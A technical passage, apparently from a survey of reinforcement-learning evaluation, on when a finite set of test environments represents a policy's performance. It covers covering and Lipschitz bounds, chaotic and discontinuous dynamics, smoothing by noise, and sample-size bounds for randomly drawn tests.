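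The repaired theorem is no more general than the covering theorem for continuous J. If J is jointly continuous and Θ is a closed box, a suitable δᵢ exists for every εᵢ. Conversely, if a suitable δᵢ exists for every εᵢ, J is jointly continuous. The practical advantage is that an evaluator can justify a bound for each parameter separately, as long as each bound holds for every setting of the other parameters.

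The argument also requires the intermediate environments to exist. They always do if Θ is a box, but not every Θ is one. The walker's parameters, for example, include the smallest and largest width of the pits in its path. Increasing the smallest width alone could push it above the largest, and no environment has such parameters. The evaluator then has to find a sequence of single-parameter changes that stays inside Θ, perhaps by increasing the largest width first.

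### One test set for many policies

Even the repaired assumption concerns a single policy, while SHED uses the same evaluation environments for every student at every stage of training. One run with 50 students, each scored at the start and after each of its 50 training environments, produces 2,550 policies, none of which exists when the set is chosen. The theorem shows that each policy has a finite set that represents it, but SHED needs one finite set that represents all of them.

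Suppose a lander policy is tested at 10 points of the square, and its performance function is

J(π,θ) = max(0, 1 − 100 × distance from θ to the nearest test).

This policy scores 1 in every test and 0 everywhere more than 0.01 from a test. If the tests are well inside the square and far enough apart, its average score is about 0.0013. The 10 original tests do not represent the policy, but it satisfies the repaired assumption with δᵢ = εᵢ/100, so the theorem applies to it. With εᵢ = 0.05 for each parameter, a grid guaranteed to represent it has 1,000 values per axis, or a million tests.

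To cover all policies with one test set, the proof needs equicontinuity across them, meaning that the same δᵢ must work for every policy as well as for every setting of the other parameters. This holds for any finite collection of policies, since we can take the smallest δᵢ. But that value is known only after training, and the evaluator needs it beforehand. For an infinite class, there may be no smallest δᵢ, because the values can shrink toward 0. Making the spikes in the example narrower and narrower gives such a class.

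Other knowledge about the policies could replace equicontinuity. For example, if there were only one parameter and performance were always a straight-line function of it, two tests would determine the performance of any policy, however steep the line. The proof with boxes cannot use such knowledge.

Equicontinuity matters most when someone uses the test scores to choose a policy. Suppose 100 policies each score 1 on 70% of Θ and 0 on nearly all the rest, with narrow slopes in between. Each policy fails in different places, scattered so finely that it passes each of 10 tests with probability 0.7, independently of the other tests and policies. A given policy passes all 10 with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 94%. An evaluator who picks the policy with the best record will therefore probably pick one with a perfect score, although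 it fails on nearly a third of Θ. If instead one δᵢ held for all 100 policies and the tests were close enough together, the error bound would hold for every policy at once, including the one chosen.

Training on the test scores has a similar effect, since it rewards improvement only at the tested points. Trained agents do specialise in this way. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* reports that even in simple domains such as gridworlds, agents need upwards of 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they trained on. Those levels are separate layouts, so the number does not carry over to gravity or wind, though agents may still specialise to the tested values of those parameters.

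Li and colleagues exclude the evaluation environments from the training of SHED's students. The teacher's reward still depends on those environments, though, and nothing in the reward stops the teacher from choosing training environments very close to them. Li and colleagues therefore report results on a separate set of test environments, so any such specialisation would not inflate their comparison with other methods. Rewarding changes in test scores also had a side effect. When they raised η to 10, the teacher at first chose environments that made the student rapidly worse, and then let it improve evenly everywhere. They suggest that this let the teacher avoid large penalties for uneven progress later. The final students still did better than those of the rival methods.

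### Grids for parameters that matter unequally

Separate bounds also let the evaluator use fewer tests for parameters that affect the score less. Suppose J changes by at most Lᵢ per unit of parameter i, whatever the values of the other parameters. Then varying parameter i alone over its whole range changes the score by at most Lᵢ·wᵢ. If the evaluator again tests the midpoints of kᵢ equal parts of that range, parameter i contributes at most eᵢ = Lᵢ·wᵢ/(2kᵢ) to the error.

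The task is to make the number of tests k₁·k₂·…·k_d as small as possible while e₁ + … + e_d stays within ε. Since kᵢ = Lᵢ·wᵢ/(2eᵢ), the number of tests is smallest when the product of the eᵢ is largest. For a fixed sum, a product of positive numbers is largest when they are all equal, so each parameter should contribute ε/d. This gives

kᵢ = d·Lᵢ·wᵢ/(2ε),

rounded up to a whole number. The less sensitive parameters get fewer tested values, and all parameters contribute equally to the error.

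For example, let Lᵢ·wᵢ be 1 for gravity and 0.2 for wind, with ε = 0.1. Then gravity needs 2 × 1/0.2 = 10 values and wind needs 2 × 0.2/0.2 = 2, which makes 20 tests. A grid with the same number of values for both parameters would need 6 of each, or 36 tests.

If the formula gives less than 1 for some parameter, one value is enough for it, and the others can share the tolerance it doesn't use. With Lᵢ·wᵢ = 0.02 for wind, testing a single wind value contributes only 0.01 to the error. That leaves 0.09 for gravity, so 6 gravity values are enough.

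These are the best grids, but other arrangements may do better. When errors from the parameters add up, the environments within tolerance of a test form a diamond, and a grid uses only the largest rectangle that fits inside it. In two dimensions, the rectangle has half the diamond's area, so comparing areas in the example rules out only test sets with fewer than 10 environments. With eight parameters, the diamond's volume is about 416 times that of the largest box inside it.

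### Theorem and practice in SHED

Li and colleagues used 10 evaluation environments for the lander, 15 for the walker and 10 for the mazes, which are far too few for the theorem to guarantee much. Their lander has three parameters when turbulence is included. If each could change the score by 1 over its range, a tolerance of 0.1 would require testing 15 values of each, or 3,375 tests in total. With only 10 tests, a grid with the same number of values for each parameter can have at most two values of each, and the theorem then guarantees only that errors are at most 0.75.

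Li and Varakantham list eight parameters for the walker's environment: the roughness of the ground, the number of stair steps, and the smallest and largest values of pit width, stump height and stair height. A grid with two values of each parameter would need 2⁸ = 256 environments. With 15 environments, a grid can include two values of at most three parameters and only one value of each of the other five.

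For the mazes, a finite representative set exists even without continuity. The teacher chooses one of three levels each for size, structure and distance to the goal, and one of five starting positions, which gives 135 combinations. ChatGPT then generates a maze for the chosen combination. The 10 evaluation environments cover at most 10 of these combinations, and the theorem does not imply that neighbouring levels lead to similar scores.

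Li and colleagues divided each parameter into ranges, drew random values from these ranges, and combined them, rather than using the grid from the proof. They considered methods that search for diverse, informative environments, but restarting the search as the students changed would have taken too much computation. Choosing a new set of environments for each student would avoid the need for equicontinuity across policies, but the entries in the teacher's list would then refer to different environments in each round.

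Even with a large evaluation set, the theorem could at most show that a student's scores accurately describe how well it performs now. SHED's diffusion model must also predict how those scores will change after more training, and two networks with identical scores everywhere may learn at different speeds. Li and colleagues checked the diffusion model on artificial data, in which a neural network computed each new list of scores from the old list and θ, with added noise. The diffusion model reproduced the distribution of new lists well, but the old list contained everything relevant about the student by construction, so the check gives no evidence that this is true of real students.

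Evaluation sets of 30 and 40 environments generally led to better lander students than the original 10. Li and colleagues take this as agreeing with the theorem, although 40 environments did slightly worse than 30. They attribute the drop to longer lists making the diffusion model harder to train on limited data. Covering arguments imply little difference between 30 and 40 anyway, because with three parameters the covering radius of well-placed tests shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3). The radius falls by only about 9% from 30 to 40, compared with 37% from 10 to 40.

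The improvement with larger sets is weak evidence for the theorem. The evaluation environments determine both the teacher's reward and the information it receives about the student, so the teacher may have chosen better because its reward reflected a broader range of conditions. The experiment also measured how good the students became, whereas the theorem is about how well scores in the evaluation set predict scores elsewhere. One could test that prediction by running many of the students on a dense grid of lander environments and recording the largest difference between a student's score in any environment and its score in the nearest evaluation environment.

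In another experiment on the lander, Li and colleagues chose evaluation environments at random without first dividing the parameters into ranges. When all parameters stayed within reasonable limits, the students sometimes performed as well as before or better. When most of the environments had extreme settings that made landing infeasible, performance fell significantly. This is plausible, since the teacher cannot tell students apart in an environment where they all fail. These results suggest that the choice of Θ mattered more than the division into ranges, at least with so few environments. They are not evidence against the theorem, under which some finite set is representative but a random set of 10 need not be.

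## When does performance vary continuously with the environment, and when does it jump?

A covering argument needs a Lipschitz constant, which we can sometimes derive from knowledge of the environment but not from test scores. When the policy does not observe θ directly, θ affects the score only through the rewards and the state transitions. If we know how sensitive these are to θ in a single step, we can bound how much the score changes over an episode.

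### A bound from transition probabilities

Suppose two environments are a distance t apart, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the same distribution over starting states. Under the smoothness condition of Modi and colleagues, for any state and action, their expected rewards differ by at most L_r·t, and the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities sum to at most L_P·t.

The policy's expected discounted return from a given state may differ between the two environments. Let D be the largest such difference over all states. The first reward contributes at most L_r·t to it. The next state may also differ, and the returns from different states lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Measured from the middle of that range, no return is larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in size, so moving probability between states changes the expected return by at most L_P·t/(2(1−γ)). (We may measure from the middle because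 the probability differences add up to zero.) And even from the same next state, the two returns can differ by D. The last two contributions begin one step later, so discounting multiplies them by γ:

D ≤ L_r·t + γ·L_P·t/(2(1−γ)) + γ·D.

Solving for D gives D ≤ L·t, where

L = L_r/(1−γ) + γ·L_P/(2(1−γ)²).

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error from evaluating a policy in an inaccurate simulator. The second term contains a square because a change of state can happen at any of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and each change affects the rewards of about that many later steps.

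With γ = 0.99, L_r = 0 and L_P = 1, L is 4,950 for a return of at most 100. Rescaling the return to between 0 and 1 reduces L to 49.5, so an accuracy of 1% requires 49.5/0.02 = 2,475 tests for one parameter and over 6 million for two. For episodes of H steps scored by their average reward, the same argument gives L = L_r + L_P·(H−1)/4, which is about 250 for 1,000 steps with the same L_r and L_P.

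Even a very simple environment can reach this bound. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step until it fails and nothing afterward, and it fails with probability θ/2 per step. Here L_P is exactly 1. The return is 100 at θ = 0 and about 50 at θ = 0.02, where the risk of failure is only 1% per step. The slope at θ = 0 is 4,950, the maximum the formula allows. Near θ = 1 the slope is below 2, so most of the tests in a uniform grid are wasted on the flatter part of the curve. An evaluator who knew this curve in advance would need only 50 well-placed tests.

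The derivation applies to any policy that chooses actions the same way in the same state, whatever the gravity, so the same L holds for all such policies. This is the equicontinuity that SHED's theorem needed but lacked. The lander policy with narrow spikes around its tests cannot exist here, because its slope of 100 exceeds the bound of 49.5. The bound also covers policies with memory if we compare identical histories instead of identical states, so a policy may infer gravity from how the craft has been falling.

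A policy that reads gravity from a sensor, however, can change its behaviour abruptly at any value of gravity, so the bound needs an extra term for how fast the policy's action probabilities change with θ. A policy that detects a test from some cue outside θ can also behave differently in real use, and continuity in θ does not limit that difference.

### Following the state in a deterministic simulator

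The lemma is useless for many physics simulators, because their next state is not random. Suppose one step under a gravity of 10 gives the craft a downward speed of 1, and the same step under a gravity of 10.001 gives it a speed of 1.0001. Each outcome has probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the absolute differences sum to 2, the largest possible value. This happens however small the change in gravity is, so no finite L_P exists. Adding normally distributed noise to the speed would make L_P finite. A small shift δ in the mean would then make the sum about 0.8·δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so L_P would still be very large if σ were small.

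The two speeds are almost equal, though, and a better measure would reflect that. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance between states instead. They consider problems in which all the random numbers for an episode can be drawn before it starts, so that each next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and one of these numbers. We can then run two environments with the same random numbers and compare how far apart their states get.

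Let K_s and K_a be the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the present state and in the action, and let K_π be the most that the policy's action can change per unit of state. A deviation between the two runs then grows by a factor of at most

ν = K_s + K_a·K_π

per step. If the two environments also send the same state and action to next states up to ζ apart, every step adds a fresh deviation of ζ. After k steps the total is at most

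ζ·(1 + ν + … + ν^(k−1)) = ζ·(ν^k − 1)/(ν − 1).

With ν = 1.05 and 200 steps, the factor multiplying ζ is about 346,000. A change in gravity that moves the state by one millionth of a unit per step could add up to about a third of a unit by the end of the episode. With ν = 0.95, the factor stays below 20 however long the episode lasts.

If the reward changes by at most K_r per unit of state, the return changes by at most K_r·ζ times the discounted sum of these factors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use this to bound how far a policy's expected return in a changed environment can be from its average return in n training episodes. Their bound also includes a similar term for a changed starting state, another that shrinks as n grows, and a measure of how flexible the class of policies is. With high probability, the bound holds for every policy in the class at once. It requires transitions, policy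 and reward to be Lipschitz, rewards to be bounded, and the random numbers to be independent from one episode to the next. The simulation lemma covers problems with discrete states. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that their bound does not, because a slight change in probability can send the agent to an entirely different state.

They also changed the environment in an experiment on a synthetic linear system, with episodes of 128 steps and a small neural network as the policy. Adding a random vector of length 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 to the starting state hardly affected the gap between training and test returns, which stayed between 0.48 and 0.66. Adding the vector to the transition function gave gaps of 11, 451, 8,260 and 73,300 respectively. This fits the idea that transition errors build up over an episode, although a shift in a random direction in an artificial system is very different from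 a change in friction.

The factor ν can badly overstate the growth because it is computed as if the policy's reactions always made a deviation worse, while a good controller's reactions reduce it. Suppose the state s becomes 1.05·s + a, and the policy chooses a = −0.1·s. Deviations shrink by a factor of 0.95 per step, so their total stays below 20·ζ. But the formula gives ν = 1.05 + 0.1 = 1.15, and an amplification of about nine trillion after 200 steps. It is much better to measure or derive the growth of the controlled system as a whole.

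Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2023), in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, prove a related bound for contextual decision processes. They compare next-state distributions by Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic outcomes, this is just the distance between them. They assume that the next-state distribution changes by at most L_T per unit of θ, and the reward by at most L_r. Within each environment, the next-state distribution and the reward must also change by at most K_P and K_r per unit of state and action, and the policy by at most K_π per unit of state. The expected return is then Lipschitz in θ with

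L = (L_r + γ·L_T·K_V)/(1−γ), where K_V = K_r·(1+K_π)/(1 − γ·K_P·(1+K_π)).

With γ = 0.99, K_P = K_π = 0.5, K_r = L_T = 1 and L_r = 0, L is about 577. If the return is at most 100, 289 tests of one parameter then give an accuracy of 1%. But the formula is valid only if γ·K_P·(1+K_π) is below 1. If a position carries over from one step to the next, K_P is at least 1, so K_π must be about 0.01 or less. Few useful policies respond so weakly to what they observe. Sabbioni and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that similar settings produce similar dynamics in real problems, and it often is. The theorem's requirement that deviations fade fast enough is harder to meet.

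### Chaotic dynamics

When deviations grow, their effect on the return depends on whether discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the deviations grow. At step k the deviation is of order ν^k and the discount is γ^k. If γ·ν is below 1, the total effect on the return is proportional to the change in θ, even in an endless episode. Otherwise the total effect can be far out of proportion to that change.

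Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) analyze that case in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. They describe the growth by the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run exponential rate at which nearby states separate, so e^λ replaces ν. If λ exceeds −ln γ, the return changes by at most a constant times t^α, with α = −ln γ/λ. This is Hölder continuity, and because α is below 1, it allows infinitely steep slopes.

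A change of size t in the starting state grows to order 1 after about ln(1/t)/λ steps. Before then, its effect is still small. After that, the rewards may be completely different, but discounting has reduced their weight to about γ^(ln(1/t)/λ), which equals t^α. Wang, Herbert and Gao prove this for changes in the starting state and in the policy's weights. The result extends to environment parameters if we treat θ as an extra part of the state that never changes, and if the transitions are also Lipschitz in θ.

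If differences grow by a factor of 1.05 per step and γ = 0.99, α is about 0.21. A covering argument still works with ω(t) = C·t^0.21, but halving the error takes about 29 times as many tests per parameter instead of twice as many. With γ = 0.9, discounting outweighs the growth, so J is Lipschitz again.

One of their examples shows that the exponent can't be improved in general. The state is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step until it reaches a limit of 1, and the cost per step is the size of the state. A state that starts at exactly 0 stays there and has zero cost. With a factor of 1.05, a state that starts at one millionth reaches the limit after about 284 steps, and even with γ = 0.99 this raises the cost by at least 5.7% of its maximum. The system is unstable at 0 but not chaotic. In other systems the guarantee is far too cautious. For instance, if the reward is constant, J is flat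 regardless of the dynamics.

To see how rough the score is in control problems, Wang, Herbert and Gao drew policy weights at random around a chosen point and measured how the variance of the scores changed with the spread of the weights. On a log-log plot of score variance against the standard deviation of the weights, the slope is about 2 if the score is Lipschitz and less if it is rougher. With γ = 0.9, the slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, and the estimated α was 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. The score of a simulated hopper was almost a straight line along the chosen direction for γ = 0.8, but so jagged for γ = 0.99 that it had no recognisable slope.

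All of these experiments varied the policy and kept the environment fixed. The paper's smallest example comes closer to varying an environment parameter. A state s between 0 and 1 becomes c·s·(1−s), and when γ is high, the return fluctuates sharply even over tiny intervals of c. In the example, c is the only weight of a linear policy, but the states would be exactly the same if c were a growth rate in the environment.

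Trained policies can also make a non-chaotic system chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated Lyapunov exponents for policies from three training algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. Without control, the exponent was 0 in every task. In the three simplest tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so small deviations died out. In the walking, standing and running tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents, so they grew. In one case, changing the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps and very different total rewards.

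Young and Pugeault perturbed the state only once in each test. A change in gravity disturbs the state at every step, so a chaotic walker should be at least as sensitive to it, but they did not test this. Chaotic movement can still produce a stable score. In the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's policies never settled down and kept circling within a region of high reward, yet the reward sequences from nearby starts converged. Young and Pugeault also found that penalising the growth of deviations during training made Dreamer V3's policies less chaotic. The smoothness of J therefore depends partly on how the policy is trained, and an evaluator can't determine it from the simulator alone.

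### Where outcomes jump

If an episode lasts a fixed, finite number of steps and its transitions, policy and rewards are all continuous, its return is continuous too, because it is a finite chain of continuous functions. This holds even for a chaotic episode, although its return may change too steeply for any practical grid of tests to capture. A jump must come from a discontinuity in one of these functions or from the rule that ends the episode.

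Contact is the most familiar source of jumps. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes two discontinuities in the usual rigid-body model. A contact force exists only while two objects touch, and friction reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding reverses. The second discontinuity disappears in a simulator that advances in time steps, because the simulator can apply just enough friction in one step to bring the object to rest. So whether J jumps can depend on the simulator as well as the physics.

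Large jumps in the score come from collisions that a small change in the environment can cause or prevent. A collision that happens either way need not make the score jump. If we drop a ball from slightly higher, it bounces slightly later, and its position at any later moment changes only slightly. Its velocity can change sign near the moment of impact, but that affects only the rewards around then. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball thrown towards a wall, which either clears the wall or hits it and drops. The paper's example varies the throw, but varying gravity has the same effect. Suppose the ball starts with horizontal and upward speeds of 10 metres per second, and a 5-metre wall stands 10 metres away. The ball reaches the wall after one second at a height of 10 − g/2 metres. If g is slightly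 below 10, the ball flies over and lands about 20 metres away, and if g is slightly above 10, it ends up at the foot of the wall.

*Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) reports similar results for a ball that had to bounce off the ground and then reach a target. Changing the ball's horizontal launch speed had little effect on the discontinuities, but changing its vertical speed shifted the bounces and created many local optima, even though the simulator, Warp, softens contacts. The outcome can therefore be much more sensitive to one parameter than to another in the same system, which the unequal grids of the previous section allow for.

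Softening replaces an abrupt contact with a force that builds up over a short distance, which makes J continuous but steep. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) calls this approach particularly fruitful for computing gradients. In a friction model that Suh and colleagues discuss, the force changes direction gradually over a narrow band of sliding speeds. Halving the width of the band makes the model more realistic but doubles the slope. Suh and colleagues also put a rounded dome on top of the wall, which turns the jump into a continuous but very steep change.

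The gradients that some simulators compute are least reliable near contact, which makes it hard to get L from them. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) finds that, in simulators with spring-like contact forces, gradient errors increase with contact stiffness, impact speed and time step size. In a hard simulator, even an exact gradient can be useless for this purpose, because it is 0 on both sides of a jump.

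Rules that end an episode early can turn a tiny difference in behavior into a large difference in return. Suppose a walker earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and the episode ends if its body drops below a set height. If it stumbles at step 50 but stays just above that height, it can still earn 950 more points. If it drops slightly lower, it earns no more. In *Lunar Lander*, the landing bonus and the crash penalty have the same effect. If the craft has gained 100 points on the way down, its return is 200 if it lands and 0 if it crashes, a difference equal to the whole range of J.

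Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, use the lander as an example of a mostly smooth environment, because landing and crashing make up a vanishingly small fraction of its states. This is a fair argument for training smooth policies, as they propose, but it is less reassuring for evaluation, because almost every episode ends in a landing or a crash.

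Thresholds in the score have the same effect. If the evaluator counts the share of episodes that reach 200 points, raising a return from 199.9 to 200 changes the episode from a failure to a success. Interpolating between 0 and 200, as in the earlier definition of J, avoids this jump. Sometimes the threshold is in the reward. Sabbioni and colleagues include a minigolf task in which the length of the putter and the friction of the green vary. The ball's motion is Lipschitz in both, but a successful shot earns 0, a short one −1 and an overshot one −100. Their bound on the return therefore does not apply, even though the motion satisfies its assumptions about the dynamics.

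The policy can also introduce jumps. If the lander's policy always picks the action its network rates highest, a tiny change in the craft's speed can switch the choice from waiting to firing. The state then shifts by the effect of one engine burst, however small the original change was. If the controlled system multiplies deviations by 0.95 at each step, the shifts from one burst add up to at most 20 times its initial effect, and the score may barely change. In an unstable system, the same burst could determine whether the craft lands or crashes.

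Policies that choose at random avoid this problem if their action probabilities change gradually. Bukharin and colleagues prove that, for rewards between −1 and 1, an observation error of at most t changes the return by at most 2·K_π·t/(1−γ)², where K_π here bounds the summed change in action probabilities per unit of observation. Their proof doesn't assume that the environment is smooth, so if θ is a constant error in a sensor, J is Lipschitz in θ even in an environment with many walls. However, with γ = 0.99 and K_π = 1, L is 100 on the scale from 0 to 1.

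Finally, some parameters are discrete. A maze wall is either present or absent, and adding one can close the only route to the goal. We can still define a distance between mazes, such as the number of walls in which they differ, and J then has a Lipschitz constant because there are finitely many mazes. But if one wall can change the score from 1 to 0, a score in one maze gives no guarantee about any other. A maze with 25 optional walls has 33,554,432 layouts, and an evaluator with no other knowledge would have to test them all. Replacing the wall with a gap of adjustable width makes the parameter continuous, but J still jumps where the gap becomes too narrow for the robot. When only one parameter is discrete, such as the number of stairs in the walker's path, the evaluator can cover the continuous parameters separately for each value of the discrete one. Five possible numbers of stairs with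 100 tests each would take 500 tests.

### How randomness smooths a jump

J can vary smoothly even when the outcome of a single episode jumps, because J is an average over many episodes. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a function that is 1 if θ + w is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, where w is normally distributed noise. The function jumps at θ = −w, so the location of the jump varies with the noise. The function's average over w is the probability that θ + w is at least 0, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ increases.

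The same happens to the ball if its upward speed varies from throw to throw. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the chance of clearing the wall falls from 97.5% to 2.5% as g rises from about 9.6 to 10.4. On the lander's gravity scale, which rescales a range of 12 to 1, the steepest slope is about 24. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.05 would need 240 tests, whereas no number would be enough without noise. Halving the noise would double the slope and the number of tests.

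If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the sum of θ and normal noise with standard deviation σ, then J is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 0.4/σ, however rough the outcome is. This can also hold for chaotic systems. Suh and colleagues point out that the expected return in such systems may be well behaved even though individual episodes are not. Young and Pugeault's measurements, and Wang, Herbert and Gao's on the pendulum and the acrobot, compare episodes from single starting points, so they may overstate how rough J is for an evaluator who averages over many starts.

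Randomness smooths J only if the value of θ at which the outcome jumps varies between draws. If the thrower's position varies along the wall instead, the outcome still switches at the same g for every throw, so J still jumps there. It is enough that, for each θ, the random draws whose outcome jumps at exactly that θ have probability 0. Almost every draw then gives an outcome that is continuous at θ, and the average of these bounded outcomes is continuous there too. *Lunar Lander*'s random initial push probably meets this condition for most crashes, since a harder push changes the wind strength at which the craft fails.

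Evaluators often reuse the same random numbers in every environment to make comparisons fair, but this partly undoes the smoothing. With 100 fixed throws, the measured success rate changes in steps of 0.01 as the environment varies. These steps come from the particular throws used and are not present in J.

One could also add noise on purpose, as many training algorithms do when they randomise a policy's actions to explore. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse this as blurring, with the same mathematics as heat spreading through a material. Fine detail disappears first. Noise with a standard deviation of half a ripple's wavelength removes more than 99% of the ripple, but only about 5% of a ripple ten times as long. When they trained a hopper to stand, training failed both with too little noise, which left the landscape jagged, and with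 too much, which erased the best solution. For quadrotors, good policies occupy such a narrow spike that the noise can flatten it.

These results again concern policy weights, but they also point to a risk in testing with noise. If the deployed policy acts without noise, noisy test runs measure a different policy. A narrow band of wind strengths in which the deployed policy always crashes could then appear in the test scores as a shallow dip that looks harmless.

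If a jump remains, an evaluator who knows where it is can divide Θ along it and cover each part separately. If the location is unknown, the tests can't determine the worst case, because a region of failure could fit between them. They can still estimate the average when the boundary is simple. A straight line across the unit square passes through at most 2k − 1 of the k² cells of a grid. With 100 cells per axis, that is less than 2% of the area, so even a completely wrong estimate in all of those cells shifts the average under equal weights by less than 0.02.

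## What can randomly drawn environments show without continuity?

An evaluator who draws the test environments independently from a distribution p can make claims about the average score or the share of failures under p even if J is discontinuous. These claims hold only with high probability, because an unlucky draw can miss the environments that matter.

### The average score

For each test, the evaluator draws θ from p and runs one episode there. The expected score of such a test is the average of J under p, since the expectation covers both the choice of environment and the randomness within the episode. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave a margin for repeated rollouts in one environment, therefore applies here too. The probability that the mean of n scores is more than ε away from the true average is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). This is no more than δ if

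n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so the evaluator needs 738 environments with one rollout in each. Halving the margin quadruples this number. The number does not depend on the dimension d, because the inequality requires only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. By contrast, guaranteeing the same margin for the average with fixed tests took at least 1,526 tests for eight parameters, even with L = 1.

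The earlier proof with fooling functions is still valid, because it builds a bad J around a known list of tests. Here J is fixed before the tests are drawn, so for any given J at most 5% of draws are misleading. Fresh draws would expose the lander policy that scores 1 only within narrow spikes around 10 known tests, but no inequality of this kind applies when the policy was trained on the test environments.

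Choosing among several policies requires a larger sample. To compare 100 policies in the same environments, the evaluator can allow each policy a 0.05/100 chance of a misleading mean. The formula then gives 1,659 environments, and with 95% confidence the margin of 0.05 holds for all 100 policies at once, including the one with the best record. The policies don't need to be equicontinuous.

### The worst of n draws

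An evaluator can also use the lowest score in the sample. Assume for now that each test gives J exactly, and let m be the lowest of n scores. We want to know how much of Θ, weighted by p, scores below m.

Consider the worst-scoring 1% of environments. If any draw lands among them, at most 1% of Θ can score below m. All n draws miss them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is below 0.05 once n reaches 299. In general, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of environments scores below m if

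n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1−ε)).

Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived this bound in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997), as did Khargonekar and Tikku independently. Control engineers wanted it because many exact worst-case problems in control are NP-hard (*Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, 2008), meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The number of draws the bound requires grows only in proportion to 1/ε, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 18,445 draws to estimate a share within 0.01.

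If a test can only succeed or fail, 299 draws without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure share is below 1%. With one failure among the 299, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would have needed 473 draws to keep it below 1%. The evaluator cannot validly plan 299 draws and extend them to 473 only if a failure occurs, because a policy with a failure share of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

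For other numbers of failures, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial probabilities. They reject the common normal approximation because it is unreliable near 0 and 1. After 299 successes and no failures, for example, it estimates the failure share as exactly 0, with no margin of error.

### Choosing a design from random scenarios

The worst-of-n bound is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2006) developed in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* for designing controllers as well as testing them. The designer draws N random scenarios, each a set of values for the uncertain parameters, and finds the design that minimizes the objective while meeting its requirements in every scenario. The requirements must be convex in the design variables, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs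 is also acceptable.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, the chosen design breaks its requirements in at most a share ε of all scenarios if

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + v),

where v is the number of design variables. The number of uncertain parameters does not matter. In their example, a controller has two adjustable gains and must limit the variance of a system's output. The third design variable is the limit itself, which the designer wants as low as possible. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 5,206 scenarios, and the resulting controller keeps the variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of systems. A sharper condition, from which this formula follows, requires only about 2,900.

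An evaluator with a finished policy chooses only one variable, the score that the policy is claimed always to reach. The highest value consistent with all the tests is the lowest observed score, m. With v = 1, the sharper condition becomes (1−ε)^N ≤ β, which is the worst-of-n bound. A larger v requires more scenarios because the design is fitted to the sample. The theorem does not help with neural networks, because their training problem is not convex and v would be the number of weights. It is better to train on one set of environments and draw another for testing.

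### How bad can the missed environments be?

A failure share below 1% implies little about how severe the failures are or where they occur. If the lowest of 299 scores is 0.82, J could still be 0 throughout the remaining 1% of Θ. On the lander's square, that 1% could be a corner with sides of 0.1, where gravity and wind are both near their maximum. With eight parameters, a cube that fills 1% of Θ has sides of 0.56, so it spans more than half the range of every parameter.

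In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) give an example that shows both the strength and the weakness of random draws. They study a control system with four uncertain parameters, which is stable if every root of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. The largest box around the default values that contains only stable systems has sides of less than 0.02. They then drew 4,603 systems at random from a box with sides of 1, which has over six million times the volume. All were stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the larger box is unstable. But whenever the first parameter equals 0.01, the polynomial has a root at 0 and the system is not stable. These systems form a slice through the whole box, and because the slice has no volume, random draws practically never land on it.

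Like the average, the share depends on p, and Bai and colleagues point out that an arbitrary choice of p can make it 0 or 1.

A Lipschitz constant adds the missing information about depth. Let p be uniform on the unit cube, and suppose that the true worst-case performance is m − h, which is h below the lowest score in the sample. Since J rises by at most L per unit of distance, it is below m everywhere within h/L of the worst environment. If that environment is in a corner of the cube, only a small part of the surrounding ball lies inside Θ, but that part still has volume (h/L)^d. So if at most 1% of Θ scores below m,

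h ≤ L·0.01^(1/d).

For one parameter this margin is 0.01·L, for two it is 0.1·L, and for eight it is 0.56·L. With L = 1 and two parameters, 299 random tests give the same margin as a grid of 25 tests, but with 95% confidence instead of certainty. With eight parameters, they give a larger margin than a single test in the centre of the cube, which is at most 0.5 away from any environment. Reducing h to 0.05 with eight parameters would take about 77 billion random tests.

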